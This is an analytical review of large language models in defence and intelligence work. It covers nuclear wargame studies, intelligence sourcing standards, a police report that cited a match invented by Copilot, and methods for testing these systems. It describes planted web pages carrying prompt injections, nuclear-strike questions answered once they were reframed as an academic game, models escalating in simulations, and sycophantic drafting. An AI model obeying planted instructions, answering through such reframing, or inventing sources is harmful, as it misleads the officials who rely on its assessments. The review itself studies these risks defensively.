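*Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026), a literature review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, bases warnings about real defence decisions on conflict simulations. This assumes that a model would advise an official the way it plays a game, and the rules of the games give reason to doubt that.

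Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the prompt told both players that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Such a prompt is very different from the question a minister who wants to avoid a war would ask.

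League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a small test of this explanation. In their first two set-ups, the models set their own goals and found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the list, rather than the goal, may explain the difference from Payne's results.

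A fixed list of options can hide the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. But most of the alternatives proposed across the sample resembled an option the model had usually chosen before, and of the rest, some were more forceful and others more restrained. The fixed list therefore distorts the results but does not explain all of the escalation.

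The wording of a prompt also affects escalation. Elbaum and Panter reran the Rivera design with Mistral 7B, a small model, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear moves. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything would have scored well. Wording can also easily increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after coercive wording, although the study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation. The effect was smaller in the nuclear benchmark, where sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear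 strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 points.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But all nine models in the study engaged with the same decision when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

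A model also faces no consequences from a simulated nuclear war, but neither do human players, and wargames encourage them to act when real officials might wait. A fair test therefore compares models with people playing the same game. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of American students in four exercises. Both the students' and the models' choices became more severe between the first and second rounds, so the exercises themselves probably caused some of the escalation.

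The models were poor stand-ins for the students. They made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random picking would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Part of the drop between rounds occurred because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The models were also compared with students rather than officials, and neither CSIS benchmark includes human answers.

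### The case for simulations

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models teach researchers about models but very little about how people would fight. They suspect that models escalate because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on accepting defeat or ending a war. They would use models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest an adversary's responses and search the transcripts, but leave the game's decisions to people.

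Payne, like League and Dawson, accepts that the games are about models and considers that a good reason to run them. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles but that models already advise human strategists. If so, governments need to know how these models behave under pressure. A test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look safe. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves. This would help settle their disagreement with Payne at little cost.

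In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay uses a model to run hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to map possible routes to nuclear use, not to predict which will occur. In these runs, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose the regional war, well before its own survival is in doubt. Keay reports that exercises with human players support this finding. But Keay gives the model insights from wargames, so the agreement may not be independent.

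The benchmarks show that models sometimes recommend escalation. None of these experiments measured whether officials who receive a model's advice make more aggressive decisions, so the effect on policy remains unknown.

### Using a simulated run at Belsar

Suppose that in 70 of 100 runs the simulated commander responds to the brigade by ambushing its supply convoys on a road the planners had overlooked. The analyst may treat this as a hypothesis and look for evidence from the real conflict, such as whether the Front has fighters near the road or has attacked convoys before. If ambushes are less frequent when the government offers talks first, the analyst may conclude that the offer changes this model's behaviour under these rules. That is a reason to consider offering talks, but the case for doing so must rest on what is known about the Front.

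The analyst must not tell the minister that an ambush is 70 per cent likely, or cite the commander's simulated reasoning as evidence of what the real commander intends. Even a hundred peaceful runs would not show that it was safe to send the brigade. If the analyst includes the simulation in the assessment, the text should name the model and state the number of runs, the goals and moves available to each side, and whether the result held when the model or wording changed.

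## Drafting assessments: sources, uncertainty and human review

When the desk officer starts on the half-page about Belsar, the file may hold coded events, a forecast, some simulation results and a few dozen news reports. The officer has to turn these into a judgement that a minister can use, and intelligence services have professional rules for doing so. An LLM's drafts are hard to review because it can imitate the look of a finished assessment very well, including the footnotes and careful wording.

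### The rules for a finished assessment

McMahon recounts how a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes helped lead Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring proper standards of analysis. That law led to the main American rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, now in force as *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft rules, on matters such as describing sources, expressing uncertainty, separating facts from judgements and considering alternatives.

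Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered note wherever the text names a source or a particular judgement depends on one. The note should lead to the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form, and a short descriptor should cover anything that affects the source's credibility, such as its age, motives or possible deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict each other. If a source might change or disappear, as a web page or a phone call can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, an agency may send out the assessment first and add full sourcing within 30 days, so a minister may act on the assessment before the full sourcing is available.

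The newer Standard 206-01 applies these requirements to open sources and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that was not public, and that it covers the citation of generative AI. According to Pangea Research, a website for open-source analysts, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The analyst must describe the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution, since a different model version or prompt can produce a different answer. If a supplier did not create the data it provides, the citation should also identify who created them, where they are hosted and what the supplier changed.

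Britain's rules have a similar origin. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, traces them to the Butler Review of 2004. The review found that key judgements before the Iraq war had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The government then created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose standards require work to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. British analysts use a fixed scale of probability words, the Probability Yardstick, and rate their confidence on a separate scale.

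Directive 203 does not mention AI drafting tools, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* governs the management of AI, not the quality of assessments. An analyst who uses an LLM must therefore meet rules that ODNI wrote for human authors.

### Footnotes that lead to the wrong place

Directive 206 requires a citation for the claim that the attack was "the Front's third in the district this year", and an LLM will readily supply one. If the model has invented the document, a reviewer can find out by searching for it. A real document that does not support the claim is harder to catch. In the Belsar case, the citation might lead to a genuine report of two earlier attacks that took place in the neighbouring district. Because the link works and the date is plausible, a reviewer will notice the mistake only by reading the report and checking the locations on a map.

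For the death toll of fourteen, the draft might cite a news agency story that does contain the number, but the agency took it from the rebels' Telegram channel. The citation is accurate, but it doesn't show that one of the combatants supplied the figure. To apply the rule about the most original source, a reviewer has to trace the figure back to the channel.

A sentence can also cite its source accurately and still add something that isn't in it. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that sees a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A summary that says the suspect drove "evasively" turns three observations into a judgement. McMahon wants the tool to report the observations first, in the original words, and then give any interpretation separately, citing a source that explains why such driving might be counter-surveillance.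 In the Belsar draft, "withdrew within the hour" could similarly become "carried out a probing attack".

Citing the AI tool does not solve these problems. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the software company Babel Street, reproduces a sample descriptor for generative AI from Standard 206-01. The descriptor names an invented platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns what the user requested but not whether the magazine published the articles the model cited. Entering the prompt again may produce a different report. It is safer to use the model to find documents and then cite those documents, as the rule about original sources also implies.

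### Planted stories and repeated ones

Suppose someone wants foreign governments to believe that the army has lost control around Belsar. They set up three websites that look like local newspapers and post stories about a third attack. A search tool looks for text that resembles the query, so it may rank a story headed "Third attack in Belsar district" above a genuine police bulletin that gives only the name of a village. The LLM then rewrites the story in the same neutral prose as the rest of the draft. The draft does not mention that the site was a week old and named no reporters, which an experienced analyst might have noticed on opening it.

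Directive 203 calls for analysts to describe possible deception, and Standard 206-01 calls for them to identify who created the information. A draft can appear to comply by citing "local media" as its source for the attack. A planted page may also contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction aimed at the model, such as a hidden line telling it to treat the site as official. Hughes and colleagues left deliberate attacks and tampering out of their study, so its recommendations do not address this danger. According to MeriTalk, Standard 206-01 directs agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. An LLM summary that nobody has compared with its sources arguably belongs in that category.

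Honest reporting can mislead a model too, because dozens of websites copy the same agency story. The sentence "several outlets confirm the attack" may be literally true in a draft even if all the outlets rely on one reporter. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that the third attack happened (odds of 1 to 4), and that a report of it is three times as likely to appear if it happened as if it did not. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 4, or 87 per cent, but three copies of one report leave the probability at 43 per cent. An analyst who counted the copies as independent reports would therefore rate the attack "very likely" instead of "unlikely" in Directive 203's vocabulary.

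The officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied were more willing to trust an AI finding when other kinds of intelligence supported it. That is sensible, but it offers no protection if the supporting source relied on the same story. For example, an embassy's contact in Belsar may have learned of the third attack from the planted website.

### Probability words without an estimate

ODNI requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of percentages.

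| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Words that express likelihood are meant to report an estimate the analyst has already made. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a pioneer of American intelligence analysis, recalled an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He wrote that the analysts' duty was to decide how likely an attack was and then to find language that conveyed exactly that.

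An LLM may write that the Front "is likely to attack again" without estimating the probability, because sentences of this kind often contain "likely". The word is on ODNI's list, so the sentence passes a vocabulary check. The ministry's forecasting model gives a 9 per cent chance of at least 25 deaths in the district over three months, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale. The two statements are compatible, because a second attack could kill nobody, but a minister who sees only the LLM's sentence will probably take it as a warning of serious violence.

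When a model has called an event "likely", asking it afterwards for a percentage may only add a number as baseless as the word. An easy check is to run the request several times on the same file. If the answer moves between "unlikely" and "likely", neither reflects a stable estimate. A consistent answer is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Directive 203 also bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood concerns the event, while confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst may think another attack is likely but have low confidence in that view because it depends on a single radio station. A draft that reads "We have high confidence that the Front is likely to attack again" breaks the rule. Software could split the sentence in two, but that would not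 tell the minister why confidence was high.

A draft that states only that the situation "remains fluid" also does not meet the directive's standard. The directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and to be as precise as they can about what will happen and when.

AI adds another number that readers can easily misunderstand. For example, they might mistake a classifier's score of 0.9 that a video shows Front fighters for a 90 per cent chance that the Front is preparing an offensive. Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limitations of AI and guidance on when an assessment should disclose that AI was used. They would give ministers a plain judgement and provide the technical detail on request.

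### Agreement with the reader

Models tend to produce answers that agree with the user's views, which a prompt can reveal. If the desk officer writes "Explain why the Front is preparing an offensive", the model will supply reasons. If the officer then asks it to meet the rule on alternatives, it may add that the attack could have been an isolated raid, but reject that explanation in half a sentence. The draft then includes the required paragraph without properly assessing the alternative.

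McMahon sets a harder test, in which the tool should state the assumptions behind each alternative and explain whether the evidence, the assumptions or the reasoning makes that alternative weaker than the main judgement. The tool should also change its conclusion when the facts change. In the surveillance example, if a later report shows that someone other than the suspect was driving, the tool should remove its references to counter-surveillance or apply them to the other driver. The desk officer can also ask a fresh copy of the model to explain why the Front is *not* preparing an offensive. If this explanation is as persuasive as the original answer, neither is much evidence about the Front.

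Hughes and colleagues warn that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, because analysts get a convenient answer so quickly that they stop looking at other sources. A system trained on old assessments may also repeat their conclusions. This makes it important to follow another tradecraft rule, which requires assessments to explain how their judgements differ from earlier ones or remain consistent with them. ODNI warns against boilerplate, and a model can easily write "This is consistent with our previous assessment" even if nobody has given it the previous assessment.

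### What the human reviewer adds

Most agencies rely on a human reviewer to catch these problems. Automation bias makes reviewers less dependable, and a more accurate model may make this worse. Suppose a draft contains twenty checkable statements. If one statement in fifty is wrong, about a third of drafts will contain an error, and the reviewer will stay alert. If the rate falls to one in two hundred, fewer than 10 per cent of drafts will contain an error, and a reviewer who has found nothing in ten drafts in a row may reasonably doubt that the eleventh needs an hour of checking.

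Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research, but they warn that checking the output by hand could use up the time saved. A manager who plans on saving the full 45 days is probably assuming that much of the output will go unchecked.

Some evidence on how officials treat AI findings comes from an exercise in the same study. After interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, the researchers gave 16 senior officials fictitious results from a machine-learning classifier in a scenario about election security. Across the research, decision-makers trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted strong assurance before acting on its findings. This looks like healthy caution rather than automation bias. However, the officials knew that the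 material came from AI and that researchers were watching, and the study acknowledges that this may have changed their behaviour. A minister who reads the half-page on Belsar may not know that a model drafted it. The exercise also examined how officials reach decisions and did not measure how many planted errors they would catch.

In the forecasting trial, a deliberately bad assistant helped people about as much as a good one. That result is more worrying on this point, though the participants had no duty to check sources. A direct test would give working analysts the same file with and without an LLM, and count the false statements that reached the final text.

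A model can also differ from human experts on the judgements that matter most. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith at the US Air Force's graduate school for strategists. Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek categorise the political objectives of past wars and compared the results with those of a human research team. ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 per cent. Among other differences, the models did not give territorial defence its proper priority. Keith concludes that decision-makers cannot blindly trust such models for high-level strategic analysis.

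The percentages measure how often the models agreed with the human team, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Historians argue about why states fought, so a second human team would also have disagreed with the first in some cases, and its score would be the natural comparison for the models' scores. Newer models may do better, but an analyst who asks a model what the Northern Front wants is asking the same type of question, and the model has much less written history to draw on. The thesis tested models alone and did not measure whether people who used them reached better conclusions.

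The case for telling readers about the use of AI rests partly on consent. *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so they rely on others to gather information and make sense of it. By that description, an analyst who has an LLM read the file and write the draft delegates the task a second time, to something the policymaker did not choose and may not know about.

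Analysts can rely too heavily on a model before there is a draft to review. If they first ask it how to frame the problem, its answer may determine which documents they open and which explanations they never consider. Someone who reads only the final text cannot see those omissions. Saving the prompts and marking the passages the model wrote would help. Junior analysts also have a reason to draft some assessments themselves, since many of them learn to judge evidence by arguing over a draft with a senior colleague.

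### The football match that never took place

One failure of sourcing and review, in a domestic policing case from England, is unusually well documented in public. Like intelligence analysts, the police collected information, judged a risk and wrote it up for people who had to make a decision.

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, a Safety Advisory Group convened by the city council advised that Maccabi's supporters should receive no tickets. After an outcry, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a report for that meeting, West Midlands Police cited a match that never took place, between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in Britain.

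*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, lists this and seven other inaccuracies. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Most of the other errors were about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

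| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
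| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Copilot may not account for every error on the list. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query, but does not identify all of them. Other errors may have come from a video call with the Dutch police on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email. Under Directive 206, an American intelligence agency that cited such a call would have had to keep a record of it for at least a year.

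AI may have contributed to the ban, but the published evidence does not show that the ban depended on it. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the ban to false information from Copilot. The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it appeared in the report eight days later. But the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained some claims from an AI search. The police also had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match.

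Several people could have caught the error by checking a list of the club's European fixtures. Cooke found that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, which senior officers nevertheless approved. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which overstated how much of the disorder in Amsterdam was the Maccabi supporters' fault. The committee added that the advisory group failed to challenge the police, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

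The force then misinformed Parliament about the source. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the match had come from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that staff had not at first told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out after MPs raised the question in December. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. A rule requiring analysts to cite their AI tools, like the one in Standard 206-01, would have helped only if the person who ran the search had followed it.

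The force suspended the tool and apologised. Guildford retired in January, though IOPC (2026), the police watchdog, said it would continue to examine his actions. In August IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford is under investigation for allegedly failing to ensure that the report was properly scrutinised. The watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

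### Disputes over what the standards require

A program can reliably check some of the rules, for example by finding a judgement without a footnote, a probability word that is not on the list, or a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood. The CIA wants its AI "co-workers" to compare whole drafts with its tradecraft standards, although it has not disclosed whether its first machine-generated report went through such a check. Air University still lists how to verify LLMs' compliance with Directive 203 as a research topic. Some of the standards are hard to check because people do not agree on what compliance means.

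On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 of the agency's reports. According to CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds published over the previous decade, and an internal review under Michael Ellis, the deputy director, also found that they fell short. The agency released redacted versions of three, on women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. In its announcement, the agency said the reports failed to be "independent of political consideration", but it did not identify a factual error in any of the three.

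All three appeared after Directive 203 took its present form in January 2015, one of them twelve days later. The CIA thus published them under the standard it now says they broke. Ratcliffe said that they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality and dated from before he became director. A critic could reply that the board is itself a political influence on analysis, because it advises the president and judges reports against what the announcement calls "the President's expectations". Both sides could cite the directive, which forbids analysts to shape their work for a particular "audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint".

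To build software that tests reports for political independence, a developer would need examples of reports that pass and fail. If the developer used the retracted products as failures, the model might learn to flag reports about women, LGBT people or contraception, however well reasoned they were. Analysts who kept receiving warnings on those subjects might stop writing about them, even when they were relevant to a conflict. New leaders could also relabel the examples later, so that a draft that would have failed the year before would pass with no visible change in the rule.

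It would be safer to limit automatic checks to rules with a clear answer and have a named reviewer judge political independence and give written reasons. Directive 203 already provides an ombudsman to whom analysts can complain about bias or politicisation, and an analyst can argue such a complaint more easily against written reasons than against a program's score.

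## Testing a system before and during use

The foreign ministry monitoring Belsar uses a classifier to find reports of attacks on civilians, a forecasting model, and an LLM that drafts text. No single score can cover all three, because their errors differ in kind and in consequence. Validation therefore begins with a written statement of what each tool is for and how much each kind of error would matter.

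The harm done by each kind of error determines when a forecast should count as a warning. If a false alarm does harm c and a missed escalation does harm m, the ministry minimises the expected harm by issuing a warning whenever the probability of escalation is above c/(c + m). If it considers a missed escalation 19 times as bad as withdrawing aid workers for nothing, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent, and it should issue a warning for Belsar's district, where the forecast is 9 per cent. If it considers a miss only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent and it should not issue one. Officials should settle the ratio before the test, because otherwise they may pick whichever threshold makes the tool look best.

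### Choosing the test cases

To avoid data leakage, the test should use events from after the model's training ended and documents from before each forecast. Statistical models need a similar separation by date. Nemkova trained the logistic regression on the earliest 60 per cent of each country's months and tested it on the rest. A random split would have let the model train on June and then be tested on May of the same war.

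The baseline for each system should be whatever the ministry would otherwise use. For the classifier, that might be a keyword search; for the forecasting model, a rule that the next three months will resemble the last three; and for the drafting tool, an analyst's unaided draft.

The share of real events in the test also has to match the share in daily work. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of reports of attacks on civilians and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other reports. In a test with 1,000 reports of attacks and 1,000 others, it flags 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision (the share of flagged reports that describe attacks) is 95 per cent. If one incoming report in a hundred describes an attack, 2,000 reports include 20 of attacks. The classifier flags 18 of these and 99 others, so its precision is 15 per cent. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 95 per cent precision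 from the test to a ministry that would get 15 per cent in daily use.

### How many events are enough

Wars seldom escalate often enough to test a system convincingly. In Nemkova's most-covered group, the regression detected all five escalations. But if the events are independent, a system with a true recall of r detects all n of them with probability rⁿ. Even a system with a true recall of 48 per cent would detect all five about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so the 95 per cent interval for the regression's recall runs from 48 to 100 per cent.

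The five events are also weak evidence that the regression is better than GPT-4o, which missed all five. If two equally good methods disagreed on five events, one of them would be right about all five by chance about 6 per cent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The regression also raised 17 false alarms in that group, while GPT-4o raised none.

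A tester needs 29 detections without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047 while 0.9²⁸ is above 0.05. This is a one-sided test, used only to check whether recall might be too low. The interval of 48 to 100 per cent is two-sided and therefore stricter, and the tester would need 36 detections without a miss to meet that standard.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A system with a true recall of 95 per cent would pass a 29-event test only 23 per cent of the time. A longer test can allow one miss in 46 events or two in 61.

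Few agencies can wait for 29 escalations. The four countries in Nemkova's most-covered group had five in 120 monthly cases, and at that rate 29 would take more than 14 years. Even 29 might be too few, because two escalations in the same war are not independent. A small test can still rule a tool out. If the tool catches only two of five escalations, the 95 per cent interval for its recall is 5 to 85 per cent, so a supplier's claim of 90 per cent is not credible.

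The same arithmetic applies to drafts. If reviewers check 15 drafts of 20 statements each and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per statement. At that rate, about 18 per cent of drafts would contain at least one error.

### Where the system fails

An average can hide a failure in one region, language or type of actor. In the study by Muki and Owolabi, for example, Mistral 7B coded 79 per cent of Nigerian events correctly but only 70 per cent of Cameroonian ones. Each subgroup needs enough events, though. Five regions, two types of actor and three languages make 30 combinations, so 29 events in each would require 870 in total. A ministry should choose in advance the differences that would change a decision, such as whether the classifier misses more attacks by soldiers than by rebels. It can collect labelled reports for such a comparison much faster than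 cases of escalation.

The categories in the data limit what such a comparison can reveal. *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023), a United Nations University discussion paper, gives an example from the incident database of the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To simplify data entry, the mission put many separate Mayi-Mayi militias into one perpetrator category, which could suggest links between groups that had none. No test on that data could show that a model confuses one of these militias with another.

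Testers also need to vary the wording and the documents. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), by a data scientist at an American defence contractor, covers systems that answer from a document store. It recommends questions whose correct answer is "no", questions with a false premise, and questions that the documents cannot answer. "Who ordered the Front's third attack in the district?" would be a good test at Belsar, because the tool should reply that the file does not show a third attack. Testers can also add typing errors to some prompts and put obsolete, contradictory or deliberately false documents in the store.

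O'Brien also suggests repeating a prompt and then asking "Are you sure?" to see whether the tool abandons a correct answer. Some variation in the answers is harmless, since there are many good ways to summarise a report, but switching between acceptable and unacceptable answers is a problem.

Nobody can test every combination of user, prompt and document. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says in its training slides that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components. Evaluators must therefore also describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks under conditions they did not test.

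Forecasts also need a calibration check, which takes more cases than people expect. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 independent forecasts of 9 per cent, from 4 to 15 of the events may happen, so 100 forecasts are too few to distinguish a true risk of 9 per cent from one of 6 per cent.

### Testing the analyst and the tool together

O'Brien recommends comparing people's success and speed with and without the LLM, and recording their expertise, workload and deadlines. O'Brien sees the practical question as how well the system supports users' tasks, which general reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict.

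To test the drafting tool, the ministry could give analysts matched files containing planted errors, such as a report from the wrong district. One group would work without the LLM, another would start from its draft, and a third would write down a judgement before seeing the draft. Reviewers would count the false statements in each text without knowing which group had written it. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether forming a view first reduces automation bias. The trial should last weeks, to show whether the analysts check less over time.

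### When the supplier changes the model

O'Brien advises keeping a system fixed during a test and repeating the test as the system is updated, because small changes can noticeably affect its performance. The ministry may make some of these changes itself, for example to the search component or the standing instructions.

The ministry should test the old and new versions of a classifier on the same reports. Suppose these include 200 known attacks on civilians, and the old version finds 180 while the new one finds 170. If each version had been tested on a different sample of 200, a gap this size could easily arise by chance. But if, on the same 200, the new version misses 15 attacks that the old one found and finds only 5 that the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The ministry should keep these reports from the supplier, or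 they may end up in the next model's training data.

Forecasting tests are harder to reuse, because a new model may have read about the events in the old test. The Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires suppliers' latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. If a model's training text ends three months before its release, only four months of events that it cannot have read about are available for testing by that deadline. Even Nemkova's 22 countries, with an escalation rate of 20 per cent, would produce only about 18 escalations in that time. An agency that adopted every new model on schedule might never finish testing a forecasting model before replacing it.

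Forecasting bots went from clearly losing against professionals to a statistical draw in about a year, so an agency that spent a year on testing could be using a much weaker model than necessary. As a reasonable compromise, staff could run the new model alongside the old one and store its forecasts unread until there are enough outcomes to compare the two.

An agency can do this only if it knows about the change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs American national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially", so a supplier might regard an adjustment to the model's tone as minor, even if it changed how often the model wrote "likely".

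### Scoring past judgements

Once a tool is in use, each log entry should contain the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model's draft and the analyst's changes. It should also include the final judgement, its probability, and the source and date that will be used to determine the outcome. Analysts need the model version to tell whether a quarter of less accurate assessments began with an update.

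The log must include reports the tool did not flag, since analysts who read only flagged reports will never find the attacks it missed. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 300 attacks in a year and leaves 10,000 reports unflagged. Staff read a random 500 of the unflagged reports and find five attacks, which suggests about 100 misses and a recall of 75 per cent. Because the sample is small, the number of misses could be anywhere from 33 to 232, and recall anywhere from 56 to 90 per cent.

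Warnings are difficult to score when people act on them. A model might give each of ten districts a 60 per cent chance of escalation, leading a ministry to send mediators to all ten. If only three escalate, the model may have been overconfident, or the mediators may have prevented escalation in about three others. If the mediators did prevent it, retraining the model on these outcomes could make it give too little weight to real warning signs.

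Some responses avoid this problem. Withdrawing aid workers from Belsar, for example, protects them but probably has little effect on whether the Front attacks. If the log records what the ministry did and when, reviewers can separately score the forecasts that prompted no attempt to stop the violence. However, those cases are likely to be milder, because ministries intervene where they expect the worst. A silent trial before launch avoids the problem because nobody acts on the forecasts. Until the trial ends, nobody knows whether the tool's warnings are worth acting on, which is a reason to withhold them even though doing so may seem wrong.

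Some outcomes remain disputed. Suppose the ministry predicted whether at least 25 people would die, and estimates of the death toll range from 18 to 31. The forecaster should name a deciding source in advance, such as UCDP's best estimate on a fixed date. Reviewers can then repeat the scoring with the low and high estimates. If the tool beats its baseline with one estimate and does worse than the baseline with the other, the test is inconclusive.

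Death counts cannot show whether a judgement about why the Front attacked is correct. Reviewers who do not know what happened next could instead assess whether the evidence available at the time supported the judgement. This would measure the quality of the reasoning, not whether the judgement was correct.

### What official guidance requires

The White House memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the American national security agencies, but sets no passing standard. It also ordered standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. It required the methods to be submitted for review before publication "where appropriate", and it allows classified versions. No version appears to be public.

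| Step | The memorandum of June 2026 | More specific guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and the cost of errors | Technology must suit its intended use; costs not mentioned | Pentagon toolkit on whether generative AI suits the need |
| Test on events after training | Not mentioned | Forecasting researchers |
| Compare with a baseline | Not mentioned | Nemkova |
| Report by region, actor and language | Not mentioned | Nemkova by news coverage, Muki and Owolabi by country and actor |
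| Vary the wording | Systems must be robust; no method | O’Brien; Muki and Owolabi want such tests to be mandatory |
| Check calibration | Not mentioned | Forecasting researchers |
| Test analyst and tool together | Not mentioned | Pentagon framework on people and systems; O’Brien |
| Retest after updates | Government approval of material changes | O’Brien |
| Keep logs and score judgements | Agencies must be able to monitor outcomes; scoring not mentioned | Standard practice in forecasting tournaments |

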